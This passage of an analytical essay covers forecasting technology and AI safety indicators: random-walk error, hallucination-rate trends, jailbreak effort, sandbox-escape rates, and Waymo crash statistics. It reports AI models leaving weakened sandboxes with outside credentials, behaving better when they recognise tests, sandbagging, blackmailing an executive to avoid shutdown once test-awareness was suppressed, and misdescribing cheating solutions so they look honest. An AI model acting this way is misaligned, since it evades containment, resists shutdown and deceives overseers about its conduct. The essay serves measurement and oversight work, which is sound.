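Scatter around a fixed line is temporary, since a model that lands above the line says nothing about where the next one will land. Technological progress often isn't like that. If a company finds a better training method a year early, its later models keep the benefit. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore use a *random walk with drift*, in which every change starts from wherever the indicator happens to be:

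y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change in the logarithm of the indicator, and K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The forecast starts from the latest value and continues at the average past rate. If the record contains m yearly changes, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

Each future year adds a shock with variance K², which gives the first term. The second term comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m, and applying it over τ years multiplies that variance by τ². The two terms are equal when the forecast period is as long as the record.

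Farmer and Lafond tested this on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. They made forecasts from past dates, using only the previous five yearly changes to predict costs up to 20 years ahead, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew over longer forecasts much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They corrected this by letting shocks carry over from one year to the next, so that a good year tends to follow a good year. With this one added parameter set to 0.63, the model matched the errors well over almost the whole 20 years. But they chose that value to fit the errors, and a direct estimate from the cost data gave only about 0.25. The higher value may compensate for something else the model leaves out.

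The test also makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs hadn't clearly fallen over the full record. A forecaster partway through that record couldn't have known which ones to drop. Still, thousands of forecasts on real technologies are much better evidence of how large forecast errors are than the fit of one line to its own data.

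The formula is harder to apply to time horizons, because the series from 2023 covers only 2.7 years up to Claude Opus 4.5. The target is 2.1 years later, so τ²/m is 1.6 and the bracket is 3.7. The series is too short to estimate K. When a forecaster estimates K from the same data as the drift, the expected squared error is multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five yearly changes and infinite for three.

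K therefore has to come from data on other technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's data, faster progress was also noisier, and K was a little over three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. For a horizon that doubles 2.8 times a year, K is about 2.1 doublings, and the probability of meeting the 167-hour target drops from 81% to 58%. If time horizons are only half as noisy as this rule implies, the probability is 66%. Applying the rule to AI is a long extrapolation, because DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, halved in cost only about 1.2 times a year. Still, the lower figures show that the 81% depends on shocks fading quickly, which nobody has shown for AI.

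### Weighting the regimes

The 81% also assumes that the average rate since 2023 will continue until the end of 2027. The same calculation gives 11% at 196 days per doubling, using the interval of 162 to 223 days that METR reported for the long trend on its original tasks. At 89 days per doubling, it gives 97% if the relative error is twice that of the 131-day estimate. METR gives no interval for the 89-day estimate.

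A forecaster can combine the three by deciding how likely each rate is to hold up to the target date:

P = w₁ · 11% + w₂ · 81% + w₃ · 97%

The weights add up to 1. They are a matter of judgment, and those in the table are only illustrations. The last column repeats the calculation from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026.

| Weights on 196, 131 and 89 days | Probability, starting from Opus 4.5 | Probability, starting from Mythos Preview |
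|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 48% | 67% |
| One third each | 63% | 77% |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 72% | 82% |
| 5%, 35%, 60% | 87% | 92% |

When the extrapolation starts from Opus 4.5, moving 10 percentage points of weight from the 131-day rate to the 196-day rate lowers the probability of meeting the date by 7 points. Moving the same weight to the 89-day rate instead raises it by less than 2 points. People who disagree about whether progress has recently become very fast can therefore still agree on this probability, as long as they agree on how likely a return to the slow rate is.

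The choice of weights matters less in the last column because by April the target was much closer. From 16 hours, the horizon needs 3.4 doublings in 633 days, or one every 187 days. Even at the slowest rate, it would reach the target only about a month late. The improvement would be larger if measurements at that level were less noisy. The calculation uses the width of Claude Opus 4.6's interval, which Lee reported as 5 to 66 hours. Even so, adding one new model raised the probability in the first row by 19 points, more than the 14 points by which including the errors in slope and scatter changed the 131-day figure.

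Choosing the weights means deciding how far to trust recent data. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, the longest record they could use, 16 yearly changes, gave the smallest errors, which is a reason to keep some weight on the slow rate. Their series contained breaks too, but too few to make old data misleading. *The latest monthly highs suggest that the 1.5°C Paris Agreement threshold will probably be exceeded before 2028* (2025), a statistical study of global warming, similarly describes structural breaks as very rare, though it warns that one would invalidate all earlier forecasts.

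That reassurance is weaker for AI, where there is good evidence of a speed-up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted in September of that year would have slightly underestimated the next year's models. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 supports the faster rates. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger.

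All three rates come from the past, so the table gives no weight to progress slower than one doubling every 196 days. Giving a 10% probability to a pause long enough to make the target unreachable would multiply every figure by 0.9, lowering 72% to 65%. The random walk already allows for some drift away from the old rate, so combining its wide errors with regime weights would count part of the uncertainty twice.

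Forecasters should average the probabilities, not the inputs. With weights of 20%, 50% and 30%, the average doubling time is 131 days, which gives a probability of 81% instead of 72% because using a single average rate ignores the chance that the slow case is right. Averaging the projected horizons is worse. If the three rates are equally likely, the average horizon passes 167 hours in late May 2027, when only the fastest of the three projections has reached that length.

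*On a new approach for estimating threshold crossing times* (De la Peña, 2011) estimates when climate projections will cross a threshold. The usual method averaged many simulated paths and found when the average crossed. De la Peña instead recorded when each path first crossed, which gives a distribution of dates. Some paths never cross, and dropping them makes the target look closer than it is. For a question with a fixed date, they count as misses.

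### By the date or on the date

If an indicator can go down again, it is more likely to reach a level by a date than to be above it on that date. For a random walk with no drift, reaching the level is exactly twice as likely in the limit of very small steps. A path that touches the level is then equally likely to finish above or below it, so counting only the paths that finish above misses half of those that reached it.

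Measurement noise has a similar effect. Suppose a safety target requires a quarterly accident rate below some limit, and the true rate stays one standard deviation above that limit for two years. Each quarterly measurement has a 16% chance of falling below the limit, so there is a 75% chance that at least one of the eight will appear to meet the target, even though the true rate never does.

Climate researchers have run into the same ambiguity. *A Statistical Reduced Complexity Climate Model for Probabilistic Analyses and Projections* (2024) finds that, with very ambitious emissions cuts, observed temperatures are very likely to exceed 1.5°C of warming at some point before 2100, but that the underlying trend has a very good chance of staying below it. Noise can also make the first crossing happen earlier. In *The latest monthly highs*, a simple trend line crosses 1.5°C between 2027 and 2031,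 while simulations with realistic variation suggest the crossing could well come sooner. A target for a noisy indicator should specify whether one measurement is enough or whether the average over, say, a year has to meet the limit.

A frontier series avoids most of this ambiguity because a worse new model doesn't lower the record. But the series rises only when a company releases a better model. A line fitted to record-setting models describes their level on release day, and it keeps rising between releases while the best available model stays the same.

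If a new record comes every two months, the best model on a randomly chosen day is on average one month old. At 131 days per doubling, this lag takes 0.23 doublings off the 0.89-doubling margin and lowers the probability of meeting the 167-hour target from 81% to about 74%. If a new record comes every six months, the probability falls to about 58%. A forecaster who knew that a company planned a major release in December 2027 could leave out most of this correction, but one who expected that release in January would need a larger correction.

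## Projecting safety scores from tests of models

The time horizon has no ceiling, and every AI company has commercial reasons to raise it. Most safety targets concern a rate, such as the share of summaries that contain an invented fact or the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards. A rate can't fall below zero, and it can change abruptly. A company that retrains its models against one kind of failure can remove most of it between two releases, while another kind gets worse because nobody was checking for it. Attackers also adapt to new safeguards, and a model may behave better during a test because it detects that it is being tested.

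Rates close to their limit carry little information. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published safety results for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, alongside those of the older o1. On the standard test of whether a model avoids giving harmful answers, 37 of the 39 scores were 0.96 or higher. The lowest was o4-mini's 0.93 for extremist propaganda, where o1 had scored a perfect 1. That difference came from o4-mini failing on two of only 30 prompts in the category, though it would look like a decline on a chart.

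### A straight line to zero

A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that an AI model presents as fact. A long-running public leaderboard from the software company Vectara measures hallucinations by having models summarise documents. A detector program then checks each summary for claims the document doesn't support.

In *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen (2025) plotted the hallucination rates of 72 models from this leaderboard against their release dates. A straight line through them fell by 3 percentage points a year and reached zero in February 2027, which implies values of about 12% in February 2023 and 6% in February 2025. The table compares this line with one through the same two points on the log-odds scale.

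| February of | Straight line through the rates | Straight line through the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 12% |
| 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 0% | 2.9% |
| 2029 | −6% | 1.4% |
| 2031 | −12% | 0.7% |

The straight line predicts negative hallucination rates from March 2027 onward. On the log-odds line, the odds of a hallucination fall by 53% every two years, so the rate keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. A forecaster who uses the log-odds line therefore has to choose a target rate above zero, such as 1%, which the line would reach around the end of 2029.

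Nielsen didn't believe the projection of zero hallucinations either. He warned that the data were very scattered and that the last edge cases are always harder than people expect. He instead forecast that hallucinations would be insignificant in most fields by 2027. That is more sensible, but it can't be checked because it has no threshold.

He also fitted a line to model size, using 62 models. The rate fell by 3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the line reached zero at about 10 trillion parameters. He expected models of that size around 2027, which agreed with the first projection. But the two projections weren't independent, because they used much the same models and newer models tend to be bigger. The second line has the same flaw as the first, since it gives a rate of −3% for a model with 100 trillion parameters.

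Both lines describe the average of a mixed group of models. The best model Nielsen mentions, a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, was already at 0.8%. A straight line falling from there by 3 points a year would have reached zero in May 2025. The leaderboard used about 1,000 documents at the time, so 0.8% means about eight faulty summaries. With a count that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.3% and 1.6%.

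### Higher rates, and three ways to count them

Two months after Nielsen's article, OpenAI reported that its newest models hallucinated more than their predecessor on PersonQA, a set of questions about public facts about people. Answering from memory is a different skill from summarising a document, so the result doesn't contradict Nielsen's data. It does show that hallucination rates depend on the task and don't necessarily fall with newer models.

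OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall than o1, so it makes more correct claims and more false ones. The company's figures support this. If the rates are shares of all questions, as they appear to be, o1 gave no definite answer to 37% of the PersonQA questions and o3 to only 8%. The first two columns of figures below are OpenAI's, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
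|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 36% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 57% | 75% |

Someone who reads only the answers will care most about the share that are wrong, which rose moderately from o1 to o3. The last column shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, and o3 is the worst of the three. Someone who sets a target of "a hallucination rate below 5%" has to specify which column it refers to.

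A model can also get a perfect score of zero in the last column by refusing every question, so a target for that column needs to be paired with a minimum share of correct answers.

### The test changes again

By late 2025, the best models had similar scores at the top of the old leaderboard, and Vectara replaced the test. The new version has more than 7,700 articles instead of 1,000. Some are much longer, and about half are difficult texts such as technical manuals. Vectara also changed the instructions to the models. Hallucination rates rose sharply. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 hallucinated in more than 10% of their summaries, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro in 13.6%. The best result was 3.3%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model.

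Nielsen's line gives just under 4% for that month. The new results do not refute it, because the old line covered easier documents. But the old series had lost its main use. Joining it to the new one would require a conversion based on models with scores on both, as with METR's two sets of tasks.

The detector matters as much as the documents. Suppose r is a model's true hallucination rate, d is the share of real hallucinations that the detector catches, and f is the share of sound summaries that it wrongly flags. Then

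measured rate = f + (d − f) · r

If d is 80% and f is 0.5%, a perfect model scores 0.5%, and o3-mini's score of 0.8% corresponds to a true rate of about 0.4%. As models' true rates approach zero, the detector's errors make up more of the scores on the chart. People also disagree about how to label some cases, such as a summary that adds a true fact the document doesn't contain.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) responded to the limits of current detectors with FaithJudge, an AI judge that sees examples annotated by people. On the FaithJudge leaderboard, which uses a different mix of tasks, the same version of o3-mini hallucinated 12.5% of the time (*EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster*, 2025), about 16 times its 0.8% rate on Vectara's old test. Going from 12.5% to 0.8% would take about seven and a half years on the log-odds line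 above, so changing the test can matter as much as years of progress along the trend.

Most of the figures for 2026 come from another test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. It calculates hallucination rates in the same way as the last column of the PersonQA table. The lowest rate in autumn 2026 was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly, or around two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and less than 5% wrongly.

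This series is already hard to extend backwards. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a different AI model to grade answers, though this had little effect on its overall index. In October it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell as a result. It also checked whether companies had raised their scores by training on the published questions, a common problem. They don't seem to have, since scores on the published and secret questions were almost identical across 86 models.

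Nielsen's date is two months away, and no single data series runs from his data to that date. Based on the tests that replaced his, models won't reach a hallucination rate of zero by then. They may never reach it. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a review of research on hallucinations, points out that even the best tools produce some false information. If the true floor is above zero, the log-odds line is too optimistic as well. A forecaster can add a floor to the formula, but a floor is as hard to estimate from early data as a ceiling.

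### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose a safeguard fails on 1% of attempts to get round it. If p is the chance of failure on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and above 99.99% in 1,000. A developer could therefore accurately report that its safeguard works 99% of the time, even though an attacker who kept trying would probably get through in an afternoon. To keep the chance of any failure in 100 attempts to 1%, the developer would need a failure rate of about 0.01% per attempt.

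If the odds of failure fell at the same pace as in the hallucination table, going from the 1% target to the 0.01% target would take another 12 years. Anyone setting a target should therefore specify whether the rate is per attempt, per user or per year, and how many attempts are assumed.

Attempts are rarely independent, and assuming they are can overstate or understate the risk. If 1% of prompts always work and the rest never do, repeating one prompt 100 times is no more likely to succeed than trying it once. But attackers change prompts that failed, build on those that nearly worked and share those that succeeded. Once somebody publishes a prompt that always works, the model's failure rate is 100% for everyone who copies it, until the developer fixes the flaw.

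For this reason, the time an expert needs to get past a model's safeguards is often a better indicator than the share of attempts that fail. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported such times in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Its experts looked for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that bypass a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, they needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

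This is real progress, but extrapolating from it would be a mistake. Going from ten minutes to seven hours is about a 42-fold increase, or one doubling every five weeks. At that pace, the effort would reach about 300 hours in another six months and roughly six years of full-time work six months later. The two measurements show what developers achieved when they put serious work into one category of request, but not how long such gains will continue. The institute also found that protection varied a lot between models and between types of request.

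The number of expert hours needed to break a safeguard also depends on the experts and their tools. If attackers get better tools, including AI systems that search for weaknesses, the same safeguard will hold for less time. A long-run series would need to retest old safeguards with new methods.

A model can easily score better on safety tests by refusing more requests, as it can on hallucination tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026 with classifiers that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the protection equally strong. If it is, the safeguards improved in a way that a chart of successful attacks would not show.

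### From 39% to 3%

Anthropic also tests whether its models stay inside a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to limit what they can reach. It deliberately weakened the sandbox and gave the models more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. The figures are the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Share of scenarios |
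|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The three Mythos models came out in June, September and November 2026. A straight line through their rates would have reached zero before Christmas. On the log-odds scale, a line from the first to the last reaches one in 1,000 in May 2027. Neither projection is reliable, because nothing suggests that a steady process produced the three rates. Mythos 5.1 had a little over half the rate of Mythos 5, whereas Mythos 5.2 had only about a seventh of the rate of Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5, a different model, has almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, which suggests that Anthropic changed how it trains both. A change like that can reduce the rate sharply once and then have little left to remove.

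The gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is not evidence of progress. In 1,800 scenarios, rates of 3.3% and 3.1% are about 59 and 56 cases, and chance would easily produce a difference of three.

Rates can also jump upwards. OpenAI's PersonQA rate rose by 0.9 in log-odds between o1 and o3. The Mythos sandbox rate fell by 0.9 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and by 2.1 between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. If the next Mythos model's rate moved by up to 1.5 in either direction, it could be anything from 0.7% to about 13%. That range is very wide for a single release, but a forecaster with three data points and no knowledge of the training has little reason to narrow it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its argument that models' propensities may change suddenly as the models grow.

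Safety indicators can also move in opposite directions for the same model. Mythos 5.1 left the sandbox about half as often as Mythos 5, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 raised the alignment risk rating from very low to low. Anyone projecting safety from the sandbox figures would have expected that rating to fall.

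The rating itself is no easier to project, because it has only a few possible values and no published thresholds between them, so it can stay the same for years and then change suddenly. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is still low, but argues that Anthropic's ratings ultimately rest on "vibes".

The sandbox rates apply to scenarios that Anthropic designed to tempt the models, and most real tasks don't require an escape. But an agent that faced 100 such scenarios would have a 96% chance of at least one breach, even at a rate of 3.1%.

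### Models that recognise the test

The outputs of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, more often included a suspicion of being tested than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*, and it can improve a safety score without changing the behaviour people care about.

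If a model recognises a share q of its tests, misbehaves at rate a in those and at rate u in the others, then

measured rate = q · a + (1 − q) · u

u is probably the rate that matters outside the laboratory. If a is lower than u, the measured rate falls as q rises, even if a and u stay constant.

The formula gives a rough check on the sandbox figures. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never left the sandbox when it recognised a test, and otherwise left it 39% of the time, as Mythos 5 did. It would then have had to recognise 92% of the scenarios as tests for the measured rate to fall to 3.1%.

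Anthropic has published an estimate of q for a different set of tests. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal states to review each transcript of an automated audit, and an AI judge scored how far the model treated the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the model's recognition of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

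If the 43% recognition rate also applied to the sandbox, and Mythos 5.2 never misbehaved when it recognised a test, its misbehaviour rate in the scenarios it didn't recognise would be 5.4%. Recognition at that level would hide less than half of the misbehaviour, and most of the fall from 39% would be real. But a weakened sandbox with conveniently placed credentials may be easier to recognise than an ordinary audit, and the methods for detecting recognition miss cases. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

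cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic measures how often recognition occurs without estimating how much it changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. That is a fair criticism, because a forecaster can't correct a trend without knowing both a and u.

Telling models that they are being tested can exaggerate an improvement in safety scores. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models faced a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that identified it as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Cheating fell from 53% of attempts for Fable 5.1 to 7% for Fable 5.2 with the line, but only from 57% to 34% without it.

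The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative. The 34% may underestimate u, since Fable 5.2 could have suspected it was being tested without anyone mentioning a test. peralice also found that the model had described some of its solutions inaccurately, in ways that made them look honest, so correct reports of cheating at first looked like mistakes by the grader.

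Anthropic's researchers have tested the effect by altering a model's internal states. In one scenario, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is hiding an affair. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* describes the result, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed the executive, but internal patterns for concepts such as "fake" were active before it answered. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, it resorted to blackmail in some of the runs. Suppressing them may have had other effects too, so the altered runs don't give a clean estimate of u, but they do show that a score of zero can depend on the model recognising the test.

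Test recognition can also distort capability scores. A model that recognizes a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately do badly on it, either to avoid restrictions or because a person has told it to hold back. Anthropic calls this *sandbagging*. It would make a dangerous capability appear to level off, and a hopeful forecaster is most likely to accept that pattern without checking.

For forecasting, the best remedy is to run each test in pairs, as peralice did, and plot both rates. If the rates fall together, the improvement is probably real. If the gap between them widens, the model is getting better at behaving well when it detects that it is being observed.

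### Safety scores that follow capability

Some safety scores rise steadily with each generation of models, and these are the easiest to extrapolate. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that such scores can rise because they track general capability. The researchers combined the scores of dozens of models on ordinary capability benchmarks into one number per model, using the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation as possible. Then they checked how closely each safety benchmark followed that number.

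Scores on many safety tests closely followed models' general capability. On TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8. A developer could therefore raise its score by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research, and present the result as progress on safety. On other tests the correlation was weak or negative. More capable models looked more dangerous on WMDP, for example, because it measures knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

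A forecaster can check for this by splitting the safety score into two parts:

log-odds of the safety score = a + b · C + e

C is the model's capability, for instance its ECI score, b is how strongly the safety score varies with capability, and e is the part of the score that capability doesn't explain. If only b · C is rising, a projection of the safety score is in effect a projection of capability. It may still be accurate, but it isn't evidence that safety is catching up with the dangers of more capable models.

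In results since 2024, several newer indicators don't simply follow capability. The UK AI Security Institute found very little relation between how capable a model was and how well its safeguards held. On Vectara's new test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a far lower hallucination rate than the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro. On FaithJudge, however, the weaker models mostly came last, so the relation between capability and hallucination can depend on the test.

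A weak relation makes the score more useful for measuring safety, because a company can't improve it just by building a bigger model. It also makes the score harder to forecast, because the only part of the formula that rises predictably has little effect on it. The rest depends on what developers choose to train for, so their plans for the next model may be a better guide to its score than the trend across the last three models.

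## Projecting rates of rare harm in use

A developer can repeat a laboratory test thousands of times, so a failure rate of 1% soon shows up. Deaths and other serious harms in real use are much rarer. If a fleet of driverless cars kills someone once every 100 million miles on average, it will probably kill no one in its first 10 million miles, and the same is true of a fleet five times as dangerous.

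A safety target for a rare harm therefore has two dates. The first is when the true rate falls below the limit, and the second is when there has been enough use to show it. The gap can be years long and depends mainly on *exposure*, the amount of use over which people count harms, such as miles driven.

### The rule of three

Suppose harms occur independently at an average rate of r per unit of exposure. Over n units the expected number is rn, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k harms:

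P(k) = e^(−rn) · (rn)^k / k!

For k = 0 this is e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the exposure has to be long enough that a system with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / r ≈ 3 / r

This is the *rule of three*. For example, 300 uses without a failure show that the failure rate is below 1%. Three years without a particular kind of AI disaster show only that such disasters happen less than once a year on average, assuming conditions stayed the same throughout.

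*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

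If deaths have occurred, the requirement is longer. The forecaster adds up the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k deaths, and finds the exposure at which the sum is 5%. With m = rn, the equation for one death is

e^(−m) · (1 + m) = 0.05, so m = 4.74

A single death therefore raises the requirement from 275 million miles to 435 million.

### Waymo's record on deaths

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 170.7 million at the end of 2025. That is a pace of about 200 million miles a year, and the last column of the table assumes it continues.

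| Deaths | Value of m | Miles needed | Waymo reaches that distance in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | July 2026 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | April 2027 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | January 2028 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million | September 2028 |

Waymo is in the last row. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counts three fatal collisions involving its cars, none of them judged to be Waymo's fault. In two, human drivers ran into the back of an empty Waymo. In the third, in Dallas in August 2026, a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body struck a Waymo.

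Waymo's fleet had two deaths in 271 million miles by the end of June, compared with about three expected at the national rate. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths over that distance 43% of the time. The 95% interval for Waymo's death rate runs from 92% below the national figure to more than twice as high, so the record is still weak evidence about deaths. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately.

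Leaving out the three deaths because Waymo didn't cause them would be fair only if the human rate also left out deaths that the driver didn't cause. If that halved the human rate, Waymo would need 550 million miles without causing a death.

The human rate is uncertain. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. At 1.4, the requirement with no deaths falls to 214 million miles. The national figure also includes motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the average, and excluding them would lengthen the requirement. Counting the vehicles involved in fatal crashes, instead of deaths, would shorten it. A two-car crash that kills one person adds one death to the national total but would appear in the record of each car, so a fleet that counts every fatal crash it is involved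 in looks worse than it is when compared with the national death rate.

### A safe fleet can fail the test

Suppose a new fleet's true death rate is 82% below the human rate from its first day. It has already met the target, but it has only a 58% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a 79% chance of driving 435 million miles with at most one. At Waymo's current pace, those distances take about 16 and 26 months.

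A fleet that is only slightly safer than people needs far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated the miles required for an 80% chance of showing an improvement:

n = λ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

H is the human death rate and λ is the fleet's. If the fleet is 20% safer, n is 11 billion miles, and if it is 5% safer, n is 215 billion. The formula approximates the Poisson distribution with a bell curve, and *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this approximation as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. For a fleet that is 82% safer, the formula gives about 150 million miles, which is impossible because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million.

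Extending the test after each death also makes it less strict. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing at 275 million miles. If it can also pass at 435 or 578 million miles, its overall chance of passing rises to about 9%.

How soon a low rate of harm can be proven depends on how fast exposure grows. In an undated post, *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death at its deployment rate at the time. If the requirement was 275 million miles, that implies about 14 million miles a year. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove more than that every month. At that rate it would cover the required mileage much sooner than Koopman estimated, but the condition of no deaths had already been broken.

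A growing total also mixes old and new versions of the software. Waymo combines them because each version alone would have too few miles. The combined rate reflects average performance over the whole record, which may be better or worse than that of the cars on the road at the target date. Restarting the count with every new version would avoid this, but Waymo might then never accumulate enough miles.

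### What the injury figures add

Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the estimated rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the distance Waymo drove, that is about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000, so chance can't explain the difference.

The comparison depends on an estimate that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, which Waymo uses to adjust the human rate upward. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's reduction would still be large, at 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* provides outside support, finding 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles.

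Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death. This figure is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The two fatal collisions before July are probably among the three, so a forecaster can't apply the 95% to deaths alone.

There are good reasons to expect fewer deaths, because Waymo's cars don't speed and have no human driver who might be drunk or distracted. But they avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer than for human drivers, while rear-end crashes were only 48% rarer. Two of the three fatal collisions were rear-end crashes.

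Cumulative figures also hide recent changes. *Data* (2026), a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, gives 0.58 injury crashes per million miles over 68.6 million miles to December 2025. By June 2026 the figure was 0.56 over 92.1 million. Subtracting the totals gives about 12 crashes in 23.5 million miles for those six months, or 0.50 per million. Chance alone could move that rate by 0.3 in either direction, so six months of data from one city are too little to show whether the cars are improving.

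### Freeways and the mix of exposure

A fleet's overall rate is an average over different kinds of driving. With only two kinds of road,

overall rate = w · f + (1 − w) · s

Here w is the share of miles on freeways, f is the freeway rate and s is the rate on other streets. Suppose injury crashes happen 0.3 times per million miles on freeways and 0.7 times elsewhere. If the freeway share of miles rises from zero to 30%, the overall rate falls from 0.70 to 0.58, although the cars are no safer on either kind of road. If the fleet then leaves the freeways, the rate returns to 0.70 and the cars appear to have become less safe.

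Waymo has made both changes. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, noted that freeway collisions are more severe because of the higher speeds. The injury rate could therefore fall while the death rate rises. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so the 82% doesn't apply to freeways.

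Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reported that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

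The November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so tracking the injury rate would not have helped predict the ban. Incursions are easier to track than serious crashes because they are more common. The June recall report listed more than a dozen, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). But nobody knows how many incursions to expect for each death, so a falling incursion count can't yet be converted into a death rate.

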